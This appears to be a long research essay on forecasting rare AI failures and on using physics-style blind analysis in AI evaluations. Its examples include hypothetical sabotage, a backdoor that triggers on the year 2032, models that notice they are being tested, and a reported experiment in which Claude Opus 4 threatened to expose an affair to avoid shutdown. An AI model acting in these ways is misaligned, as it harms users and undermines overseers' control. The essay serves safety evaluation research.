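In the original paper, this formula has the wrong sign in front of $b$. Undoing the double logarithm turns the forecast back into a probability, $p=e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

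To check such forecasts, the researchers used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For every query, they calculated the elicitation probability, here the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for answers too unlikely ever to be seen. They then used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had made them from.

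The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Some misses were large, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline.

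Both the line and the baseline forecast what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%. When such queries were too rare to expect any in the test set, the line's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the baseline's by a factor of 2,000 or more.

A single sentence doesn't represent harmful answers in general well, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted every answer that contained a key term. The method correctly predicted, three times out of four, whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But these forecasts depended on earlier failures. If a query produces no harmful answers in 100 tries, its estimated probability is zero and its score is minus infinity, so fitting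 the line requires ten queries that have already produced at least one harmful answer. The method can forecast before any failure only when the tester can calculate the probability of failure directly.

The researchers also tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. For questions where no prompt in the test set made the model favor the bad answer, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

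### A worked forecast

Suppose the developer could calculate the probability of sabotage for each of 1,000 test tasks. The highest is one in a million and the tenth-highest is one in a billion, with the second- through ninth-highest on the line between them. Running each task a few times would almost certainly show no sabotage.

The tenth-highest value estimates the level that one task in 100 exceeds, and the highest does the same for one task in 1,000. Between them the probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5. With this score, a straight line means that every further tenfold increase in tasks divides the exponent by 1.5 again:

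| Number of tasks | Forecast probability of sabotage in the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |
| 10 million (a day's traffic) | 6.5% |

The formula gives the same result. Here $a=-5.679$ and $b=-21.820$, and the natural logarithm of 10 million is 16.118, so

$$Q=-\frac{16.118-21.820}{-5.679}\approx-1.004,\qquad p=e^{-e^{1.004}}\approx6.5\%$$

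Averaged over the whole tail, the same line implies an overall rate of about 130 acts of sabotage per billion tasks, or 1.3 a day. The average over the 1,000 test tasks is much lower, about one per billion, because over 90% of the risk comes from the riskiest one in 10,000 tasks, and a test of 1,000 usually contains none of those.

A forecast that extrapolates this far is very sensitive to the slope of the line. With the same tenth-highest value, a highest value of 1 in 10 million would give a forecast of 0.3% for a day's traffic, while 1 in 100,000 would give 33%. Two random sets of 1,000 tasks could easily differ by that much. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the riskiest of $n$ tasks will exceed $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time, so $Q(n)$ is not an upper limit.

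The developer would also need a way to estimate the elicitation probabilities. The probability of sabotage can't be computed in one pass, as it can for a fixed sentence, and running each task 100 times would give 1,000 zeros. Anthropic's researchers suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate small elicitation probabilities with less compute, though the forecast would then omit any failures that the sampling missed.

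### Why forecasts run high, and when they run low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes the errors in these forecasts, which overshoot on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 random scores lies, on average, well above the level that one in 1,000 exceeds, while the tenth-highest lies close to the level that one in 100 exceeds. The fitted line therefore rises too fast, and the overshoot increases with the length of the forecast.

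Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average overshoot and confirmed it in a million simulated trials. They measured it in units of the expected rise in the worst score when the number of tasks grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The overshoot is 0.79 units for a tenfold extrapolation, 1.53 for a hundredfold one and 2.26 for a thousandfold one. Correcting for it in the worked example would lower the forecast for a million tasks from 1.7% to a few tenths of a percent. The bias also fits Anthropic's finding that about two-thirds of the forecasts were too high.

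A curved tail adds another error. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but its tail falls off faster and faster. About one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and one in 32,000 lies more than four above it. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those two points predicts one in 1.3 million above five standard deviations, but the true figure is one in 3.5 million. Here the line overestimates how often extreme values occur, which is the safer error, but it would underestimate this for a tail that bends the other way.

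The worst underestimates come from a rare kind of failure that the test happens to miss. If a share $\epsilon$ of all tasks can trigger it, the probability that it is absent from $M$ test tasks but present among $N$ tasks in use is

$$(1-\epsilon)^{M}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^{N}\right]\approx e^{-M\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right)$$

One example is the earlier model whose cue for sabotage appears in one task in 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks will miss the cue 99% of the time, and a day's traffic will contain it about 100 times. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and the forecast is too low by however much worse the tasks with the cue are. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that correcting the forecast by its past errors can't solve this. Two models can have the same scores on ordinary tasks, and therefore the same forecast, while only one has the hidden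 failure.

They also scored real conversations between people and ChatGPT on several measures, including the length of the answer and its toxicity. When they used a sample of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000, the average error ranged from an underestimate for one measure to an overestimate for toxicity of about three times the built-in bias. Toxicity appears to have a ceiling, and a straight-line forecast continues past it. A developer therefore can't assume that a line that worked for one behavior will work for another.

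### Training a model to fail predictably

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to fit the forecast. They make a forecast from a small set of tasks, compare it with the worst scores in a larger set, and train the model to reduce the difference.

Without further restrictions, this training often made models more predictable by making them worse. In one example, a small language model was told to keep a password secret. Before training, the line's forecast was a 35% probability that the most effective prompt would extract the password, but the true probability was 93%. After training, the forecast and the true probability were both about 98%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any change that would reduce the forecast error by raising the risk on a task.

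With this restriction, training a model with 0.6 billion parameters reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst-case leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. Training the model directly to keep the secret made it equally safe, but reduced the forecast error less than 20-fold and changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts far more. Forecasting improved much less in a model with 8 billion parameters, where three runs reduced the error by an average factor of 1.4.

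The rare failures in these experiments came from the roughly 0.3% of prompts that an optimizer had tuned to extract the password. The final evaluation used new passwords but the same kind of attack as in training. The results therefore show that training can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but a developer with no examples of a failure can't include it in the training tasks.

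### Extrapolating from a less safe copy

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extrapolate across models instead of across tasks. A developer often has a less safe version of its model in which the behavior is common. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the less safe version was a copy with the refusal direction completely removed. Angell and colleagues had removed it only partly from their models.

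Before choosing a token, each version assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every possible next token. The method blends the two sets of logits:

$$\text{logits}_\alpha=\alpha\cdot\text{logits}_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the blend is the unsafe copy, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri start near the original and lower $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until the blend complies with the harmful request at least half the time. Then they raise $\alpha$ again, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stop when none of them complies. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rises, so they extend that line to $\alpha=1$. For example, if the blend complies 40% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 4% at $\alpha=0.7$, the rate falls tenfold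 for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, and the forecast for the original model is about one in 800.

The 30-fold reduction in sampling comes from a sorting test. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and checked how well each method could separate those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from the rest. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. But a method can rank requests correctly while getting every rate wrong by the same factor, so the test doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, although Pernice and Aranguri's version of importance sampling drew answers straight from the unsafe copy, without the mixing and early switching that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights under control.

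Importance sampling converges on the right answer if the developer draws enough samples from a suitable proposal. With straight-line extrapolation, more samples only locate the line more precisely, and the forecast stays wrong if the true relationship bends before $\alpha=1$. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method requires a second model in which the behavior is more common.

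For sabotage, that second model may be hard to find. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to do what users ask, but that is little evidence of whether it would damage their files on its own initiative. The developer could train a copy to commit sabotage, but the blend would then measure how quickly the effect of that training fades as the original model's share grows. The original might have a reason to commit sabotage that the copy doesn't share.

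The method also estimates the rate for one fixed request, whereas Anthropic's method forecasts the highest rate among many requests. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that Anthropic's trend may reflect the variety of requests in a collection more than the randomness of the model's answers. A developer could combine the two methods by using blended models to estimate the probability of failure on each request, then fitting the line to the ten highest estimates, but the resulting forecast would rely on two extrapolations.

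### Looking inside the model

Some failures may be almost impossible to provoke from outside. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that silently checks with every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves well until the answer is yes, then does something completely different. A tester could show it newspaper articles with the dates changed to 2032, but a capable model would probably notice other details that didn't fit and conclude that it was being tested. The check must exist somewhere in the model's internal calculations, so a method that examines them might find it.

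Less convincing inputs might then be enough. Suppose the model also checks who is president and a few other facts. Nobody can get all of these right for 2032, but a tester can fill them in at random. Even if no single document is convincing, a method that follows the model's internal calculations could detect that several checks would together trigger the bad behavior, and estimate how often they would all pass.

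The experiments so far are much simpler. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random tokens to models with one to four layers. A model's ranking a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one stood in for a catastrophe. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and they took the true rates from billions of runs.

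Their best method based on the model's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. It records the logits for $n$ random inputs and splits each set into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial sets of logits, and calculates the share in which the target token has the highest logit. With 100,000 inputs there are 10 billion combinations, but sorting avoids the need to check them one by one.

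Recombining the parts assumes that they vary independently. If a high value in the first part tends to come with a second part that cancels it, the estimate will be too high. In the experiments, quadratic logit decomposition did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token. Hilton said a year later that methods that treat the model as a black box still performed best.

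In 2026, Parulekar and Liu returned to the same benchmark with a form of splitting that works on a model's internal activity instead of its text. Text changes by whole tokens, but internal activity varies continuously, so the method can move the activity toward the target token in small steps. This largely avoids the estimates of zero that searches over text often return. But some of the resulting activity may not correspond to any possible text, and the estimate depends on a formula fitted to ordinary activity. That formula may not describe extreme activity well.

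Parulekar and Liu also showed that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes underestimates. Under a rule that treats errors in both directions about equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Under a rule that penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because it usually overestimates. A developer making a safety claim might well prefer such a method, but any particular estimate could still be too low.

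### Competing with sampling

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose research focuses on this problem. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Random sampling is far too slow for this, because training would need a new estimate every time the model changed.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what an understanding of structure could save. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

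$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Observing even one catastrophe by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The smaller number of samples is enough only if the three conditions are independent. If a single cue made all three true at once, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million samples wouldn't reliably show the difference, since the cue might appear only a few times or not at all. ARC's method would therefore have to use the way the model works to establish that the conditions are independent.

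ARC calls an estimate of this kind mechanistic because it is derived from the model's structure, without assuming that tested inputs represent the others. Suppose a program outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put its average output at about 1. Without an explanation for the pattern, a mechanistic estimate would include those 100 outputs but not treat them as evidence about the rest.

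The goal of the research is the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that every neural network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling can. In simplified form, if the algorithm may take as long as $N$ runs of the network, its estimate $\hat G$ should satisfy

$$\left(\hat G-\text{true average}\right)^2\le\frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

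The right-hand side is the expected squared error of $N$ random samples. The explanation may be far too complicated for any person to follow, since only the algorithm has to use it. ARC also conjectures that finding the explanation would take about as much computing as training the network, which would roughly double the total computing needed.

This standard is easy to meet for very rare events because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, a guess of zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, an estimate from a million samples has an expected squared error of about $10^{-15}$. Guessing zero has a squared error of $10^{-18}$, a thousand times smaller, yet the guess is useless for deciding whether the model is safe. Matching sampling is therefore not enough for ARC's purpose. ARC hopes that an algorithm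 able to match sampling on every network, including ones with little structure to exploit, will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

There is evidence for part of this program. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. The method uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than random sampling, in theory and in experiments. But it applies to networks with random weights, before any training. A model that checks for 2032 would have learned the check in training, and no published method can yet find such a check in a large language model and calculate how often it would succeed.

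### Checking a forecast against held-out tasks

The straight-line forecast extrapolates from the ten highest scores, blending extrapolates from the failure rates of less safe models, and quadratic logit decomposition recombines activity already recorded. A failure with a separate cause, such as a cue that no test task contains, may not show up in any of this data. ARC's approach might detect it, because the response to the cue is in the weights even if nothing triggers it, but only if the explanation of the model covers the part that produces the response.

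Developers can at least check whether the visible trend holds within the range of their tests. If the developer had elicitation probabilities for all 100,000 of its tasks, it could fit the line to 1,000 of them, forecast the highest probability among the other 99,000, and compare the forecast with the actual value. Repeating this with other sets of 1,000 would show how much the forecasts vary. Anthropic's researchers tested their forecasts similarly, but over at most three orders of magnitude, and their test queries and later queries came from the same source. They suggest continuing the comparison after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

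If a line has held from 1,000 tasks to 100,000, a developer can reasonably extend it to the ten million tasks that customers send in a day, as long as those tasks are of the same kind. The line can't predict the effect of a cue that appears in one task per million, because the developer's 100,000 tasks would probably not contain that cue.

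## How do physicists keep their expectations out of the result?

Every method so far leaves decisions to the analyst, such as which events count, which data to throw out as faulty and when to stop checking. If she can see how each decision changes the result, she may unintentionally push it toward the answer she expects. Physicists call this experimenter's bias. Klein and Roodman point out in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that, unlike with other biases in a measurement, nobody can estimate its size. An experimenter can work out how far a faulty thermometer distorted her result, but not how far her hopes did. Physicists therefore try to prevent the bias by blinding, which means hiding the result, or whatever would reveal it, until they have fixed the method of analysis.

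### How the bias gets in

Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a common routine. A physicist compares her result with accepted theory or with other experiments. If they disagree, she looks for a bug in her analysis, probably finds one, and keeps searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable. Each correction may be legitimate, but her mistake is to stop when the answer looks right, whether or not she has found all the important errors.

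Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100 but the accepted value is 104. A physicist's analysis contains two errors, one that lowers the result by 6 and one that raises it by 4, so she first gets 98. She looks for the reason her result differs from the accepted value, corrects the error that lowers it, gets 104 and publishes with the other error still in place. The next experimenter then has one more reason to expect 104.

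Bias can also enter through the selection rules, or cuts, that determine which events to keep. A wide range of settings for a cut may work about equally well, while the result varies at random within that range. Klein and Roodman calculate how much a little favoritism can do. Take 2,500 background events in the region where a new particle might show up, and apply ten cuts that each keep 90% of them. About 872 events should survive. If the physicist has tuned every cut so that it keeps 1% more events than it should in that region, the surplus in standard deviations is

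$$\frac{(1.01^{10}-1)\times872}{\sqrt{872}}\approx3.1$$

Chance alone would produce a surplus this large about once in a thousand searches. Klein and Roodman concede that a 1% bias in every cut isn't easy to achieve unless the physicist works hard at it or starts from a lucky fluctuation.

Searches for very rare events are more vulnerable to bias, because the result may depend on one or two events. Nearly every event has something unusual about it, so a physicist who examines it closely can find a reason to keep it or throw it out. Throwing it out makes the upper limit lower than the data justify, and keeping it may lead to a false discovery. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that LZ, an underground detector in South Dakota, recorded a single particle interaction that its physicists have great difficulty explaining by known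 backgrounds. This one event isn't enough to claim a discovery, but if a cut had happened to remove it, the physicists would have seen no hint of one.

### How good the evidence is

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of expectations influencing a result. Four measurements from the 1930s cluster about 17 kilometers per second below the modern value. A later study of their errors speculated that each investigator had looked for mistakes until the result came close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

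Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in more than 80 newer measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average available when it was made and with the average from 2004. To measure the disagreement, they used χ², which divides each difference by its expected size, squares it, and adds up the results. The total should be close to the number of measurements. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the 2004 averages, so the results were closer to the averages the experimenters could already have read than to the better values that came later. Klein and Roodman don't find the effect striking, and they note that they chose the four quantities themselves.

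Barlow mentions published particle properties that drift a long way over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. He also cites measurements of the electroweak force from two colliders, LEP and the SLC, which agree with one another and with theory "far too well". Independent results should scatter by about as much as their error bars imply. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes a set of B meson lifetime measurements with a χ² of 4.5 where about 13 was expected. Agreement that close happens by chance only 1.5% of the time. Physicists also often cite a fit to solar neutrino data with a χ² of 70 where about 81 was expected, but this example is much weaker because agreement that close happens by chance about one time in five.

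All of this has other possible explanations. Experiments that share a technique also share its undiscovered errors, so their results agree and then shift together when somebody introduces a better technique. Critics of blinding think this accounts for the historical shifts, and Klein and Roodman accept that it could. This explanation fits the speed-of-light measurements less well, because the four low results came from different techniques. Overestimated uncertainties could also explain agreement that is too close. Barlow himself complains that physicists often guess a systematic uncertainty and then inflate the guess to be safe, which would produce the same low χ² even if nobody favored a particular answer.

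A more direct case involves free quarks. Quarks make up protons, and physicists have never reliably observed one on its own. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (Lyons, 2016) reports that the physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that an experiment claiming to have found free quarks relied on several corrections to the raw data and on decisions about which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group never published another result on free quarks. That isn't a retraction, but it seems to count against the original claim.

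### The hidden signal box

The modern practice began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its physicists were looking for decays of the neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, into a muon and an electron. They had no reason to expect any under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, but they could have detected such a decay even if it occurred only once in about 100 billion kaon decays.

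The particles from a real decay would have had a combined mass close to the kaon's and almost no net momentum at right angles to the beam. The team hid every event in a box around those two values and worked on the rest. Most of the background came from ordinary decays into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion then turned into a muon. The neutrino carries off energy, so the measured mass of these events is too low. The team tuned its cuts on events outside the box with more sideways momentum. When it opened the box, it found no events and published an upper limit.

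*Kaon Rare Decays* (Komatsubara, 2001) describes a further check that is now part of the procedure. Before opening the box, analysts predict the number of background events in the regions around it and compare that with the number they find there. A later kaon experiment, KTeV, expected 1.06 background events in its signal region for another rare decay and found two. Background alone would produce two or more about 29% of the time, so KTeV published an upper limit. Because the cuts were already frozen, nobody could look for a reason to discard the two events and get a tighter limit.

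The hidden-box method requires physicists to know where a signal would appear and to estimate the background without looking there. Klein and Roodman recommend making the box somewhat larger than the region physicists expect to use, since they can shrink it later but can't enlarge it. In a search for a new particle of unknown mass, physicists have no obvious place to put the box.

### The hidden offset

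For a precise measurement, physicists can show the analysts all the data and hide only the answer. Frank Dunnington did this in the early 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. To calculate the ratio, he needed the angle between his electron source and his detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340°, and measured it only when he was ready to publish.

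Modern experiments usually let a computer add a secret number. KTeV's analysts, who also measured a subtle difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, saw only

$$x_{\text{hidden}}=\pm x+C$$

The program chose the constant $C$ and the sign at random. The unknown sign kept the analysts from seeing whether a correction had raised or lowered the true result. They had to reveal the sign early to evaluate their systematic uncertainties, but $C$ stayed secret until a week before they announced the result.

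The muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, hid its answer from its own physicists in two ways. A muon behaves like a tiny spinning magnet, and in a magnetic field its axis turns at a rate that theory predicts very precisely. When the first results came out in 2021, the measurements differed from the prediction of the time by 4.2 standard deviations, so physicists had strong hopes both for and against a real discrepancy. Measuring the rate takes an accurate clock, and one way to hide the answer was to run the main clock at a secret frequency. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), the frequency was known only to two people outside the collaboration. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) gives its range as 39.997 to 39.999 megahertz, against a nominal 40. In relative terms, that range is about 400 times as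 wide as the experiment's final uncertainty.

The second layer kept the analysis teams from influencing one another. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that each team picked a phrase, which a program turned into a secret shift of up to about 24 parts per million. The same phrase always gave the same shift, so a team could compare versions of its own analysis, but different teams could not compare results. After all the teams had finished and reviewers had examined their work, the teams switched to a common shift and compared results, still without knowing the real answer. For the second and third runs, *New results from the Muon g-2 Experiment* (2023) reports that the collaboration met in Liverpool in July 2023, found no outstanding questions and voted unanimously to unblind. The result agreed very well with that of the first run.

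Theorists' predictions could also drift toward the measured value. Part of the prediction is calculated from other experiments' data, and *Muon g-2* (2024) describes a blinding scheme for that calculation in which someone outside the group sets the offsets.

### Tuning on data that won't count

Physicists can't hide a count with an offset, because anyone with the data can count the events. They can instead develop the analysis on a small random sample and then discard that sample. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, did this with 10% of its data in an early search for short bursts. Any cuts tuned to chance features of the sample had no advantage in the remaining 90%.

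Klein and Roodman caution that this only prevents analysts from tuning to random fluctuations, since the sample still gives them a rough idea of the answer. Analysts may also learn little about rare backgrounds from the sample. If the 10% sample contains no background events, the rule of three allows an average of up to three in a sample of that size, and therefore up to 27 in the rest of the data. A larger sample would provide more information about the background, but discarding it would leave less data for the final result.

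### Secretly planted events

In September 2010, a few people working on LIGO and its European partner Virgo secretly moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would. Their colleagues knew that such a test might happen, but not when. They found the signal, analyzed it for months and prepared a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they learned that the signal was artificial. The test covered the whole search, including the researchers' judgment about whether the signal was real.

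Dark matter experiments plant many weaker events, a practice they call salting. LUX, the predecessor of LZ, looked for the two flashes that a dark matter particle would cause by striking a nucleus in a tank of liquid xenon. According to *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016), the team made its salt by pairing real flashes from a calibration with radioactive hydrogen, so that their relative brightness matched that of flashes from a struck nucleus. They set the number and energies of the fakes partly at random and added them to the data at an early stage of processing. A person outside the collaboration kept the list of fakes. There were about 100, according to *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019), and the analysts could use all the data the detector produced. LZ has since adopted salting.

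CDMSlite, another dark matter search, replaced some of its real events with fake ones. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports 393 fakes, of which 105 remained in the signal region after all the cuts, alongside 401 real events. The team had aimed for a false signal one to three times as large as the upper limit it expected to set, so the analysts could not treat an apparent excess as evidence of dark matter.

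If analysts know that events were only added to the data, they know the real count can't be higher than the one they see. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada avoided this problem by adding an unknown number of events from neutrons that cosmic rays had knocked loose in the detector, and removing an unknown share, between 20% and 40%, of all events. Its blind measurement of neutrinos from the sun agreed closely with its earlier one.

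*Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) points out that the main difficulty with salting, or adding fake events to the data, is making the fakes believable. If analysts can identify the fake events, salting doesn't hide which events are real.

### Unblinding, and mistakes found afterwards

Large collaborations unblind in stages. The STAR collaboration at Brookhaven compared collisions of two kinds of nuclei without telling its analysts which was which. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019) describes the steps. The analysts wrote and documented their code and estimated their uncertainties, then gave everything to a review committee. Once the committee was satisfied, the analysts froze the code and ran it on the fully labeled data. Reviewers then checked that the frozen version had produced the results.

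The strict rule is to accept the result, whatever it is. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) counts an analysis as fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to change no step after unblinding. Lyons describes an unwritten exception for cases where people would think you stupid not to make a change. His example is a dark matter search whose candidate events all occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

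Klein and Roodman also see no reason to publish a result that the team knows is wrong. If the box contains obvious background because the team forgot a cut, the team can count those events as background and accept a weaker limit. It can also apply the missing cut, as long as it assesses the effect on the statistics and tells readers that it made the cut after unblinding. Ideally, it chooses between these two options before opening the box. It must not adjust cuts to remove or save particular events.

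LUX had to use the exception when its physicists removed the salt and found two groups of events that clearly hadn't come from the liquid xenon. In one group, a single light sensor at the edge of the detector had collected about 80% of the first flash. The team added two cuts, tuned them only on calibration data so that they kept more than 99% of good events, and disclosed all this in the paper. This was reasonable, but removing events after unblinding can tighten an upper limit, so it would help readers to see the limit with and without the new cuts. A group at the University of California, Irvine, which tested Newton's law of gravity in the 1980s, followed a similar principle when it improved its analysis but still published its earlier result.

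### Whether blinding is worth the trouble

Blinding usually slows an analysis, and critics argue that it also makes systematic errors harder to find. Physicists often discover detector faults by following up odd results. If they can't see the signal region, they may miss a fault that affects only that region. Even salting doesn't fully solve this. LUX's analysts could see all their events, yet they identified the two odd groups only after the fake events were removed, perhaps because until then any strange event might have been fake.

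Hiding data may also conceal an obvious discovery. Klein and Roodman acknowledge this risk with a story from the physicist Burton Richter about a search for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had put the decay's rate below about one in a million, so the searchers concentrated on reducing background. Then they heard that CERN had seen the decay at about one in 10,000. They looked in the right place and found a signal they could have seen on the first day. Klein and Roodman reply that full access to a small part of the data would have revealed such a large signal, and that a good scheme hides as little as possible.

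Roodman goes further and writes that agreement with earlier results contains no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct, which seems too strong. If the earlier experiments were good, a large disagreement makes a mistake more likely. But a result that agrees may contain as many mistakes, and an analyst who can see the answer is less likely to look for them. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) count exposure to unexpected patterns among the benefits of blinding, though its critics fear the opposite.

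Blinding is easiest to justify for precise measurements. An offset hides a single number and lets physicists inspect every plot of the detector's behavior, so it interferes little with the analysis and is worth using even if the historical evidence of bias is weak. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) argues for it especially where physicists already disagree about the value. A hidden box interferes more, but a search that expects only a handful of events is more easily biased by a cut chosen to give the desired result. Neither method removes other systematic uncertainties or stops deliberate cheating. Klein and Roodman also doubt that any blind technique can work when people pick out signals by inspecting events one at a time, which is how a developer would review transcripts flagged for sabotage.

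In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) is more skeptical of blinding in searches at the Large Hadron Collider. Some of these searches look for departures of a few tenths of a percent from a background that theory predicts only to within a few percent. Analysts therefore can't fix a reliable expectation in advance, and any surprise will lead to long checks on open data anyway. Chekanov adds that traditional blinding has produced no unexpected discoveries beyond the Standard Model in recent decades. This is weak evidence against blinding, because the open analyses that Chekanov praises mostly found particles that theory had predicted, such as the W boson and the top quark. Chekanov also admits that it is hard to say how many false discoveries blinding has prevented.

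The same paper shows that physicists use the word "blind" for quite different procedures. In the strictest, analysts fix everything beforehand and publish whatever they find. Chekanov's example is the discovery of the Higgs boson. A looser version starts the same way but allows changes after unblinding, such as increasing the systematic uncertainties, which makes an unwelcome discrepancy look smaller. Others let analysts look at part of the signal region in advance, or at all of it if they use standard cuts developed by another group. Chekanov concedes that this last type could be considered no blinding at all. Physicists often don't specify in their articles which version they used, so Chekanov advises teams to agree on one before the search and describe it in the paper.

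## Who should be kept blind in an AI evaluation?

Expectations can enter an AI evaluation through the analysts, who set the rules and calculate the rate, and through the judges, who decide whether each output counts as dangerous. (Keeping the model itself from recognizing the test is a separate problem.)

Suppose reviewers confirm two acts of sabotage in the developer's 100,000 tasks, which puts the 95% upper limit at 63 per million. An analyst then notices that a software tool crashed during both tasks and excludes them, which lowers the limit to 30 per million. A crash may be a good reason to exclude a task, but she looked for crashes only in the two transcripts that showed sabotage, and tools may have crashed in hundreds of the tasks she kept.

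### What an evaluator can adjust

An evaluator who has seen the results can still change at least five things, including the scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) and the checkpoint (the saved version of the model that the results describe).

| Choice | A change that lowers the measured rate | A change that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sabotage | Leave out damage that somebody later undid | Count clumsy mistakes as sabotage |
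| Judge's prompt and threshold | Tell the judge to flag only clear cases | Tell it to flag anything suspicious |
| Excluded transcripts | Drop tasks in which a tool failed | Drop tasks that the model refused or never finished |
| Scaffold | Add a step in which the model checks its plan | Remove the harmless ways to reach the goal |
| Checkpoint | Report the best-behaved version | Report the worst-behaved version |

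A developer that hopes to release a model benefits from the changes in the middle column. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), by Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehavior, notes that trustworthy results matter especially when a decision against release would cost a company a lot of money, because the company may fight the decision in court.

The changes on the right help researchers who want to demonstrate a danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers let models read the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said the idea was to "purposely create a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible". If a model tried a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive,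 the team added a line saying that the executive was on a plane. This is a sensible test of whether a model can resort to blackmail, but the rate of blackmail it produces is little guide to the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic was also testing its own model, so both interests can exist within one company.

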